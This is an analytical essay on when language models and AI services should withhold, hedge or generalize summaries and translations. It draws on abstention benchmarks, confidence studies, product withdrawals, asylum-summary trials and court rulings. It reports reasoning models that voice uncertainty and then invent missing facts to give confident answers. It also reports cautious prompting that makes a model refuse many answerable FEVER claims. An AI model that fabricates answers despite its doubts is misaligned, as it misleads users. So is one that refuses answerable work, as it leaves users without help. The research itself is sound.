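A vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give. The right response is to ask what the dog weighs. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions of this kind. They combined 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, missing details, outdated facts or no known answer. A model counted as declining if it said "I don't know", asked for clarification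 or pointed out the problem.

Models declined almost every question in one set that nobody can answer, but made almost no correct refusals on a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters declined about equally well on average, although larger models usually do better on ordinary benchmarks.

Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced correct refusals by 24% on average in the two models that Kirichenko and colleagues could compare with a version without it. Correct refusals also fell in mathematics, where they had made problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. Some models expressed uncertainty while reasoning, then invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish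 solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. These findings fit the argument about incentives, since reasoning training typically rewards correct final answers.

AbstentionBench tested models from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, which developers have since replaced. Its figures also depend on a small language model that judged whether each response was a refusal, and was right about 88% of the time on a human-labelled sample.

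Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report newer results in *Twin Worlds* on questions with evidence in the prompt. They tested GPT-5.1 with an ordinary prompt and with one that encouraged it to decline. HotpotQA questions require combining several passages, and FEVER contains claims to check, some without enough evidence. The FaithEval items had unanswerable or misleading passages, so declining was always right. Accuracy includes correct refusals.

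| Test | Declined, ordinary prompt | Declined, cautious prompt | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.1% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 91.4% |
| FEVER | 32.1% | 84.3% | 62.6% | 40.0% |
| FaithEval | 5.1% | 38.7% | 5.1% | 38.7% |

With the cautious prompt, GPT-5.1 still answered most of the FaithEval questions, but it declined so much of FEVER that its accuracy fell by more than a third. A provider can't fix both problems by making the prompt more or less cautious.

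Nguyen and colleagues' own method uses a rule outside the model to decide when to decline. It replaces the names in the question and the evidence with invented ones, asks the model again and checks whether the answer changes to match. For example, a model that answered from the evidence should give the new name of a company's director, while the answers of a model that relied on memory will probably disagree. With three such substitutions per question, the method declined 70.1% of the FaithEval items and raised accuracy on FEVER to 65.5%. The same test might expose a summary that adds facts from the model's training data, but it would miss many misreadings, since a model could misread both versions in the same way.

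### Whether the wording reveals a guess

A model that doesn't decline could still warn readers by hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how often models hedge without being asked to. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without the detail that identified the subject. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

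The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions. Their answers were wrong 39.1% of the time on full questions and 52.0% of the time on incomplete ones. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging separated right from wrong answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.56. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned what was missing or stated an assumption about it.

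Sadi and colleagues' "no hedge" group includes plain statements and answers with words such as "likely". Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used words like "definitely", so the models rarely insisted that a wrong answer was right. The system prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The study left out questions about a passage.

Hedging would be even less useful inside a summary or translation. If a translated hospital letter reads "Mr Hughes should probably take 50 micrograms a day", the reader will think the doctor was unsure of the dose. A warning about the translation has to be kept separate from the translated text, because adding it to the text would be another translation error.

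### Confidence inside the model

Models may have a usable measure of confidence even when their hedging is weak. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that internal confidence affects whether a model declines. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded the probability of the chosen answer, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining. The models tended to decline the questions on which their confidence had been low, and confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the alternative explanations the researchers tested.

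To test whether this was cause or mere correlation, the researchers changed the confidence signal inside Gemma 3 27B:

1. They took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence.
2. They averaged the model's internal vectors for each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one.
3. They added a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's internal state while it processed new questions.

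Adding the vector made the model decline less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often. However, the model gave declining an average probability of 12% in the high-confidence group of questions and 27% in the low-confidence group, so the vector may partly represent a tendency to decline rather than confidence. An additional analysis suggested that adding or subtracting the vector mainly shifted confidence between declining and the real answers, rather than changing the rule for acting on that confidence.

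The prompt encouraged declining by warning the models that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Even so, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4% of the questions, and Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis. The other models' decisions also depended partly on the confidence they stated when asked, which separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the answer probabilities did. A model that acts on its confidence can therefore still decline the wrong questions.

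The signal may also be too weak to stop an answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much more strongly ten small models favoured starting an answer than a refusal, before the models wrote anything. This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. Two of the three datasets included a passage, so this result is closer to summarization than the multiple-choice experiment is. But the models still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the network that promoted an answer tended to act in earlier layers than the parts that promoted a refusal, which often failed to outweigh them.

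The researchers then trained a small, separate classifier on the activity of these parts, and it used the information already in the models better than the models did. Its decisions about whether to answer were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preferences, and it refused answerable questions less often.

### Training against an outside rule

Training a model to decline can also change how well it answers, which makes it hard to compare with an outside rule. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing TruthRL with outside confidence scores applied to the same starting model, setting the threshold so that both answered the same share of questions.

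Suppose the starting model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. An outside rule withholds 300 answers, 255 of them wrong, so 145 of the 700 answers shown are wrong, or 20.7%. A trained model might decline 300 questions equally well but also correct 35 of the remaining wrong answers, which would reduce the selective risk to 110 out of 700, or 15.7%. In general,

selective risk = e / c − g − d × (1 − c) / c

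where e is the starting model's error rate, c is coverage, g is the net number of corrected answers as a share of those shown, and d is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. In the example, e is 40%, c is 70%, g is 5% and d is 85%.

In the real experiment, which covered three models and three sets of factual questions, TruthRL improved the answers in all nine combinations, with an average g of 5.07%. These are the averages for d:

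| Method | Withheld answers that would have been wrong |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 59.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

TruthRL looks much better at declining when compared with answer probability, but only because answer probability is a poor score. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten additional answers, reveals disagreement that a single answer can't show. It did slightly better than TruthRL in six of the nine combinations and slightly worse in three, so TruthRL had no average advantage at declining. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. It also takes less compute to run, since it needs no extra answers.

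Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and used an outside score to decide when to withhold an answer. The score came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal vectors whether an answer is right. The probe takes little computation to run but needs labelled answers. At equal coverage, the selective risk averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL. The whole advantage came from Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, and the other two models did slightly worse than with TruthRL. Accuracy training also often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so a provider that retrains its model should fit the probe again.

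The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered short questions from memory, so we can learn little about summaries from the exact figures. But the practical advantages of an outside rule should still apply. A provider can change a threshold in a minute to suit menus or medical letters, but may have to retrain a model to change how often it declines. A model that declines also leaves no output to rate, so the provider can't easily find out whether the translation would have been good.

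A model's own refusal can work where an outside gate fails. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested an instruction to decline, an outside gate, and both together on 50 questions. The gate combined three signals: agreement among three answers, stability when the question was reworded, and the share of the answer's words found in the supplied text. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o picked one and repeated it consistently, and the gate let through seven of ten such answers. With the instruction, the model declined all ten, but it also refused one of ten answerable questions, while the gate refused none.

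The combination did no better than the instruction alone for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but it helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which followed the instruction less reliably. The test was small and the models are old, but the gate's weakness clearly matters for summaries. For example, the summary "From Monday, tap water is safe again in Mill Lane only" takes most of its words from the notice but reverses its advice. A provider that uses an outside rule could still let the model decline when the request itself is faulty, such as when a user selects German but pastes Turkish.

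### Saying less instead of nothing

Withholding a long summary because of one doubtful date discards a lot of good text. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose replacing uncertain details with more general statements, which they call Selective Abstraction. Their method has four stages:

1. The model writes a text as usual.
2. It splits the text into separate claims.
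3. It states its confidence in each claim. For any claim below the threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, rates them and keeps the most specific one that passes. If none passes, it drops the claim.
4. It combines the remaining claims into a new text.

For example, it might replace an uncertain date of birth with the month and year, or with the year alone.

Imagine this letter from a housing association:

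"The lift in Block C will be out of service from 14 to 18 March while engineers replace the cable. Residents who cannot use the stairs should ring Mrs Okafor by 10 March to arrange help."

A model's summary gives the wrong repair and the wrong deadline. With a threshold of 0.85, the method might change it as follows:

| Claim in the first summary | Confidence | Claim in the new summary | Confidence |
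|---|---|---|---|
| The lift in Block C is out of service from 14 to 18 March. | 0.95 | Unchanged | 0.95 |
| Engineers will fit a new motor. | 0.60 | Engineers will work on the lift. | 0.97 |
| Residents who cannot use the stairs should ring Mrs Okafor. | 0.92 | Unchanged | 0.92 |
| They should ring by 12 March. | 0.50 | They should ring before the work starts. | 0.90 |

A summary can be true and still leave out a detail the reader needs. Every claim in the new summary is true, and the reader still learns that there is a reason to ring early. But the summary omits the exact date, which was in the letter, and someone who rings on 13 March will be too late.

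Removing detail can also make a statement less safe. "Tap water is safe again from Monday" has less detail than the notice about Mill Lane, but it makes a stronger claim because it drops the exception. Similarly, changing "some adults under 60 in a small trial" to "people" broadens a medical finding. The method is only safe if each new version follows from the one before it, so the model may remove details but has to keep exceptions and limits.

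Goren and colleagues tested the method with five language models on two collections of long factual texts, such as biographies. They measured the trade-off between the share of false claims and the amount of information kept, averaged over all thresholds. By this measure, generalizing doubtful claims was up to 36% better than deleting them. An automated fact-checker compared the claims with Wikipedia, so the result concerns truth in general rather than faithfulness to a source. The method also relies mainly on the confidence levels that models output when prompted, so a wrong deadline will stay in if the model gives it high confidence.

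Translation offers less room to omit or generalize uncertain details, because readers expect a summary to leave things out but assume that a translation is complete. If a contract gives a deadline of 10 March and the translation says "in March", the reader has no reason to suspect that the contract is more precise. Sometimes no vaguer wording would be useful either. The French word "avocat" can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and no general English word that covers both would make sense on a greengrocer's sign.

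A less specific translation works best when the target language would otherwise force the model to add a detail the source lacks. If the model can't tell whether Dari's single pronoun means "he" or "she" in an asylum seeker's statement, it could write "they", which would be no vaguer than the Dari.

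## What do services do with output they do not trust, and does it help users?

When a score marks an output as doubtful, the service still has to show the user something, and what it shows affects where the threshold should be. Under Chow's rule, a service shows an output only if its chance of being bad is below a / c, where a is the harm from withholding an output and c is the harm from showing a bad one. The earlier examples treated a as fixed, but it depends on what the user gets instead. Suppose a wrong summary does 100 units of harm. If an empty box does 10 units of harm, the limit is 10%. If the service shows the original text instead, and having to read it does only 2 units of harm, the limit falls to 2%. A provider with a good fallback can therefore be much stricter.

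### The choices and their costs

| Choice | What the user gets | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the output | A message that no summary or translation is available | The task remains undone |
| Show the source | The original text | Reading time, or no help at all if the user can't read the language |
| Attach a warning | The doubtful output with a notice | Having to decide whether to believe it |
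| Send it to a person | A checked output, later | Waiting, perhaps a fee, and a stranger reading a private text |
| Switch off the feature for a language or type of content | Nothing, however good the output would have been | Losing the good outputs as well |

If the user pasted the text in, hiding the output has the same effect as showing the source, because the user already has the source. The two differ when the service fetched the text itself, as it does with search results and phone notifications. The source of a summary contains everything the user needs but takes longer to read. This adds a few seconds for the Mill Lane notice, but someone with a 50-page contract has to do the reading they wanted to avoid. The source of a translation helps mainly if the user can show it to somebody who knows the language.

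The effect of a warning is harder to predict because it depends on the reader. Suppose a share h of readers heed it and ignore the output, which costs them a each, and the rest rely on the output. If p is the probability that the output is bad, the average cost is

h × a + (1 − h) × p × c

If readers heed a warning at random, the expected loss always lies between that of withholding the output and that of showing it without a warning. Suppose the output is wrong with probability p = 20%, and relying on a wrong output does harm c = 20a, where a is the loss from going without the output. The expected loss is then 4a if the service shows the output without a warning, a if it withholds it, and 2.5a if it adds a warning that half the readers heed. A bare warning can do better than this if the readers who heed it are those whom an error would harm most, such as someone measuring out medicine rather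 than someone choosing lunch from a menu.

A warning also becomes more useful if readers can check the output. Suppose checking costs k and reveals a share s of the bad outputs, which the reader then discards. The average cost becomes

k + p × s × a + p × (1 − s) × c

If a check adds 0.2a to the total and catches 90% of bad outputs, the total is 0.78a, which is better than withholding. If it catches only half, the total is 2.3a. So a provider that wants to warn instead of withhold needs to give readers an easy and reliable way to check.

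### Withholding one output or switching off the feature

A service that uses a confidence threshold checks each output before anyone sees it. A cruder method is to switch off the feature for a whole language or type of content. This needs no confidence score, but it leaves users with no output for that language or content. Apple, Facebook and Google have all done this after journalists published bad examples, when users had already seen the errors.

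Apple's phones can summarize a stack of notifications in a line or two. Soon after the feature's release, the BBC published several reports that it was spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*, one summary claimed that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in its beta software. It kept them for other apps but set them in italics, warned new users of unexpected results, and let people turn them off for individual apps from the lock screen.

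The suspension probably cost users little. A headline is already a summary, so readers who lost Apple's version still had the publisher's.

The news summaries came back six months later. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) describes a test version, released on 22 July, that let users choose whether to have summaries for each category of app. Apple said it had addressed the problems with headlines, and it labelled each news summary as the work of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Users who enabled news summaries saw a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* also mentions an option to report a bad summary. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* confirms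 that the finished version kept the feature.

Apple replaced a complete withdrawal with a choice and a general warning. The choice is useful, but the warning isn't specific to doubtful summaries, so it can't help readers tell false ones from true ones. Readers who follow the advice to verify a summary also have to open the app, which takes longer than reading the original headline would have.

Facebook switched off Burmese translation on 28 August 2018, 13 days after Reuters published an investigation into hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Reuters had found a Burmese post that called for all Rohingya to be killed, which Facebook had translated into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook said that the article and feedback from users had prompted the decision. The Irrawaddy, a Myanmar news outlet, carried the Reuters report.

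Withholding that translation would clearly have been better than showing it, because an English speaker who sees Burmese script knows they haven't understood the post, while one who reads a sentence about a rainbow doesn't see the threat. Still, people who couldn't read Burmese also lost any correct translations the feature had produced.

The feature was back by January 2020, according to The Jakarta Post's *Facebook apologizes after vulgar translation of Chinese leader's name* (2020). It translated the name of China's president, Xi Jinping, as "Mr Shithole" during his visit to Myanmar. Facebook apologised and took more than 24 hours to correct the error, according to Global Voices' *Facebook apologizes for translating Chinese leader Xi Jinping's name as Mr Shithole* (2020). Google Translate translated the name correctly. A temporary rule against any translation containing that phrase could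 have hidden the error while engineers looked for the cause, and few users would have missed anything.

Google's withdrawal in January 2026 was much narrower. Its AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The Guardian had found misleading health summaries, including advice to people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, which can be the opposite of what they need. Others gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that the values depend on age, sex and other factors, so a person with liver disease might think their result was fine.

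Google then stopped showing overviews for two plainly worded questions about normal liver test results. Blocking particular questions protects only the users who word them that way. According to Mathur (2026), in *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, reporters who typed "LFT reference range" (LFT stands for "liver function test") still got an overview at first. The two blocked questions also still worked in AI Mode, Google's separate AI search, as Hindustan Times' *Google quietly pulls AI summaries for select medical search queries* points out.

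Google's fallback for the blocked questions was sensible. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) reports that users saw short excerpts from ordinary search results instead. Google disputed much of the criticism. Its clinicians had reviewed the examples and concluded that in many instances the information was not inaccurate and was supported by high-quality websites. Thubron's *Google removes AI answers from some medical searches after experts warn* reports that Google left up criticised overviews on cancer and mental health because they linked to reputable sources and included guidance on when to seek expert advice.

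Using a reputable source does little to prevent omissions. The liver ranges may well have matched their source pages, so they could have passed a check for unsupported statements. They were dangerous because they came without an explanation of whom they applied to.

Public complaints are also an unreliable way to find errors. The BBC could see false headlines under its own name and had a strong reason to object, but a patient who misunderstands a translated letter may never learn that the translation was wrong. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform and users have no way to report it. If so, companies will mostly hear about errors that journalists go looking for.

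### Checking every summary by hand

In 2024, the Home Office, the British interior ministry, tried having specialists review machine summaries before anyone used them. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to summarize transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. The trial's design and results are in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

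The pilot had two eight-week phases. In the first, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 worked without it. Technical specialists checked every summary and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had missing information. Staff then handled those cases in the usual way, using the transcript. In abstention terms, coverage was 91%, the specialists' checks provided the score, and the transcript was the fallback.

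Decision-makers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Staff recorded the data themselves, for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. The saving does not include the specialists' time. To find an omission, a specialist has to compare the summary with the transcript, and if that takes more than 23 minutes, checking takes longer than the time the tool saves.

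Even after specialists had removed the worst summaries, 23% of users were not fully confident in the information. This figure probably comes from the survey after the first phase, which had 26 responses, so it would be six people. In the same survey, 77% felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% felt it gave the right amount of information.

Some users complained that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple. That was a poor trade-off, because a page number beside each claim would let a decision-maker check a doubtful date in seconds. However, references can't reveal facts that the summary omits.

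Sampled decisions from the two groups were similar in quality, and reviewers traced none of the faults they found to the tool. This is mildly reassuring about the checked summaries, but it is little evidence of how well decision-makers would do with the 9% that specialists had removed.

The Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament of 20 April, repeated the pilot's figures and said the tool was not yet in operational use. A week later it was. An MP had asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers, and Norris replied on 28 April that the tool had become operational the day before. His answer describes these safeguards:

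- Decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim.
- The department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions, including whether staff considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim.
- A way for staff to report errors in summaries was still "being set out", modelled on the inbox for a related search tool.

In the pilot, a specialist checked each summary before a decision-maker saw it. The question was about this check, but Norris did not mention one. If that check no longer exists and the tool still makes as many errors as in the pilot, about 90 flawed summaries in every 1,000 would reach decision-makers.

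The main safeguard, then, is the decision-maker's duty to read everything. Reading the transcript closely can catch an error, but it also reduces the time saved. Reading the summary first is also risky because false summaries can distort people's memory of the original. Routine quality checks happen after the decision, so they can correct a summary's effects only once an applicant has received the wrong answer.

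The British digital rights group Open Rights Group objects in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that omissions from a summary may affect cases in ways that are neither transparent nor predictable. The applicant would often be the best person to spot an omission because they gave the interview. But the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses the tools in their cases, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*. Showing the summary to the applicant or their lawyer would add a check with little extra work for decision-makers, although it would take time and the applicant might need a translation.

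### What the law requires

In the United States, health providers that receive federal money may not rely on machine translation alone for important texts. The rule is section 92.201(c)(3) of title 45 in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these situations:

- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of someone with limited English.
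- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The rule is still in force, although a federal court struck down other parts of the same 2024 regulation, which concern gender identity, in October 2025. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced on 1 June that the core protections remain in effect, and confirmed in the official notice the next day that all the provisions the court did not strike down still apply.

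This requirement is a form of abstention that depends on the text and its use instead of a confidence score, so a discharge letter needs a translator however confident the model is. Under Chow's rule, the harm from an error would be so great that hardly any machine translation could be used without review. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* reports that HHS justified the requirement with studies whose error rates it considered too high for actual use. Machine translation has improved since HHS proposed the rule in 2022, but a low average error rate still wouldn't show which letter has the wrong dose.

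The duty causes delays, especially in languages with few qualified translators. A perfect translation of discharge instructions is of limited use if it arrives three days after the patient has gone home. The duty also falls on the health provider, so it doesn't protect a patient who pastes an English letter into a free translator at home.

German courts have begun to decide who is responsible for a false summary. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled on 28 May in a case that a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary brought against Google. When a user searched for the publisher's shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, an AI Overview answered "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers.

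The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process the complaint at that address and referred them to an online form. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the system had combined and rephrased the sources and added claims that none of them contained. In Germany, an ordinary search engine is usually liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The judges saw less reason to give overviews this protection because people can use the internet without them.

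Several of the court's arguments are relevant to the choice of fallback. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges replied that being able to disprove a statement does not excuse the person who made it. They noted that the overview was understandable on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Google's later overviews were different, but the judges did not consider this enough because the old claims might return.

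The judgment doesn't settle whether a clear warning would have protected Google. But the judges thought Google could check an overview against the pages it was based on, which is essentially what an entailment model does. Such a check might well have caught the invented connection between the companies, since no source supported it.

The decision is provisional because the court made it in preliminary injunction proceedings (TCI Law, *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*). Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*). A Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in a different context in early June, treating AI Overviews as another form of search result. The Decoder expects Google to cite that decision (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly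 liable for AI-generated search overview*, 2026).

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees a trend towards provider liability, citing rulings from courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and a possible appeal of the Hamm case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. If he is right, providers will have a stronger motive to withhold doubtful summaries. That motive would be greater for false claims, such as a fraud accusation that a company can sue over, than for omissions, because readers can't sue over a missing warning they never learn about.

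### Can warnings improve decisions?

Controlled studies suggest that warnings help most when they let people find the error for themselves. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Nikita Mehandru and colleagues tested this by asking physicians to decide whether to show a patient machine-translated discharge instructions from emergency departments. Some physicians were helped by quality estimation, and others saw a back-translation into English.

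Quality estimation helped physicians accept good translations and reject bad ones. Back-translation helped them detect more of the errors that could harm a patient, including many that quality estimation alone had missed. This is probably because a physician may not know what to do with a middling score but will notice at once if "stop if you feel dizzy" comes back as "take a tablet if you feel dizzy".

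Back-translation can miss errors. Suppose a translator of a chess book wrongly renders "bishop" as "évêque", the French word for the clergyman. "Évêque" translates back into English as "bishop", which hides the error. Back-translation can also make a correct translation look wrong. For example, "avocado" correctly translated as "avocat" may come back as "lawyer".

Dayeon Ki, Kevin Duh and Marine Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, studied people who knew only one language. The participants decided whether to share a machine translation, first without any feedback and then with one of four kinds:

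- highlights on the words that might be wrong
- an explanation of the translation's quality, written by a language model
- a back-translation
- a table of questions about the text, which allowed them to compare the source's answers with the translation's

Every type of feedback except the highlights significantly improved the accuracy of participants' decisions and how appropriately they relied on the translations. The tables of questions worked best, and participants rated them the most helpful and the least tiring. For the hospital letter, such a table might list the question "How much should Mr Hughes take?" with the answers "50 micrograms" and "50 milligrams" side by side. A highlight on "milligrams" would only mark a possible error in a language the reader can't read.

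Participants always saw the feedback after making a first decision, so some of the improvement could come from thinking again, though that can't explain why some kinds of feedback worked better than others. A bigger concern is that the results may not carry over to ordinary use, because the participants' task was to judge translations, while someone messaging their landlord mostly wants to send the message.

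In an earlier study, *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021), Vilém Zouhar and colleagues had people write texts for translation into Czech or Estonian, languages they did not know. Back-translation made people more confident in the translations but did not make the translations better. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. A back-translation may help people decide whether to send a translation without helping them improve it. It may also reassure people too easily, because fluent English makes them confident even when the Czech is wrong.

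None of this supports relying on a label such as "AI-generated" alone to protect users. In the staged-accident experiment, believing that software had written the false summary hardly protected people.

### Warnings that readers ignore, and trust in the rest

One objection to warnings is that people stop noticing them, and many readers would reasonably ignore a warning after ten false alarms in a row. In the service with 10,000 requests and 800 bad outputs, a warning on every output would be unnecessary 92% of the time. If the service warned only about the 2,000 outputs with the worst scores, 480 of which were bad, the warning would still be unnecessary 76% of the time.

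A provider can show warnings on fewer outputs, or say in each warning what may be wrong. A warning such as "The dose in this translation may not match the original" tells the reader what to check, and a pharmacist could check it in a minute. But specific warnings require a quality estimator that can locate errors, and existing estimators often mark the wrong words. Where errors are both likely and dangerous, withholding the output is safer because it doesn't depend on the reader paying attention to a warning.

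Putting warnings on only some items can make false items without warnings seem more accurate. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found this effect with news headlines, not translations, in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In an experiment with 5,271 people, warnings made false headlines seem somewhat less accurate, but false headlines without a warning seemed more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings at all. Participants apparently took the missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline.

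The same could happen when a service withholds outputs, since the ones it shows may seem approved. Some extra trust would be justified, because withholding halved the error rate in the worked example. But that rate rose to 15% when users began to send different texts, and readers who had learned to trust the service would have no way of knowing about the increase.

In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, and the unmarked false ones no longer benefited from lacking a warning. A translation service could likewise state which texts a human translator has reviewed and which have only passed an automatic check. These labels would be honest and useful if the reviewers had enough time to check the texts.

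### Overloaded reviewers

If a service sent 2,000 outputs to human reviewers and each took five minutes to check, the reviewers would spend 167 hours and find nothing wrong with 1,520 of the outputs. A reviewer who rarely finds an error may start to approve texts too quickly. Even translators who had to check every sentence of machine-translated Wikipedia articles missed errors.

A provider can reduce the load on human reviewers by sending them only texts where an error would matter. For example, it can put a warning on a doubtful translation of a restaurant menu but send a doubtful translation of a medical letter to a translator. Ranking outputs by how suspicious they are also helps. In the study of Pali scriptures, most of the major errors were in the tenth of translations that the best scores ranked as most suspicious. However, a fixed number of reviewers can't cope with every shift in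 traffic, because more unfamiliar text means more doubtful outputs, and errors are hardest to predict in such text.

The information shown to reviewers also affects their accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Elizabeth Bondi, Raphael Koster and colleagues asked people to judge wildlife photographs that an AI system had passed on because its confidence was low. People were more accurate when the researchers told them that the system had deferred to them but did not show them its prediction.

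For a translator, the equivalent would be to work from the source without the machine's draft. This could keep the translator from repeating the draft's errors, but it would take up much of the time that machine translation saves. That may be worthwhile for a single critical sentence, such as one that states a dose. Judging a photograph is a much simpler task than translating a letter, so the benefit may not apply to translation.

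### Users who go elsewhere

A user who gets no translation still needs to understand the text. They may ask a bilingual neighbour, which exposes their private affairs, or a child, who may not know the medical terms in either language. They may also paste the text into another program, which takes seconds. OpenAI says that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users submit a health-related prompt every week, according to Gizmodo, so ChatGPT is an obvious alternative for people who lose a health overview.

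Withholding can lose its benefit if users turn to another tool. In the worked example, withholding 2,000 outputs keeps 480 bad ones from users. If half of those 2,000 users turn to a tool that makes errors on 30% of such texts, they receive 300 bad outputs there, so users see only 180 fewer bad outputs overall. If the other tool's error rate is 50%, they receive 500, which is 20 more than if the service had withheld nothing.

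A safety argument about users has to count harm wherever it happens, even though the provider may not be legally responsible for another company's errors. The provider can better defend a refusal by pointing out that it gives users useful information. Someone who has just read that a letter is too damaged to translate reliably may be more suspicious of the next translation. The message has to give the reason, because a user who reads only "Something went wrong" is likely to assume the fault is temporary and try elsewhere.

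The harm from withholding a doubtful translation also depends on how long the user can wait. A tourist can do without a museum leaflet. But if a patient and a nurse share no language at two in the morning and no interpreter answers the phone, a doubtful translation with a back-translation beside it may be safer than no translation. They can ask the question again in simpler words, point to the medicine, and compare the answers. If a discharge letter can wait until the morning, the hospital could show the untranslated original with its interpreter's number next to it, so the patient can call the interpreter instead of turning to another chatbot.
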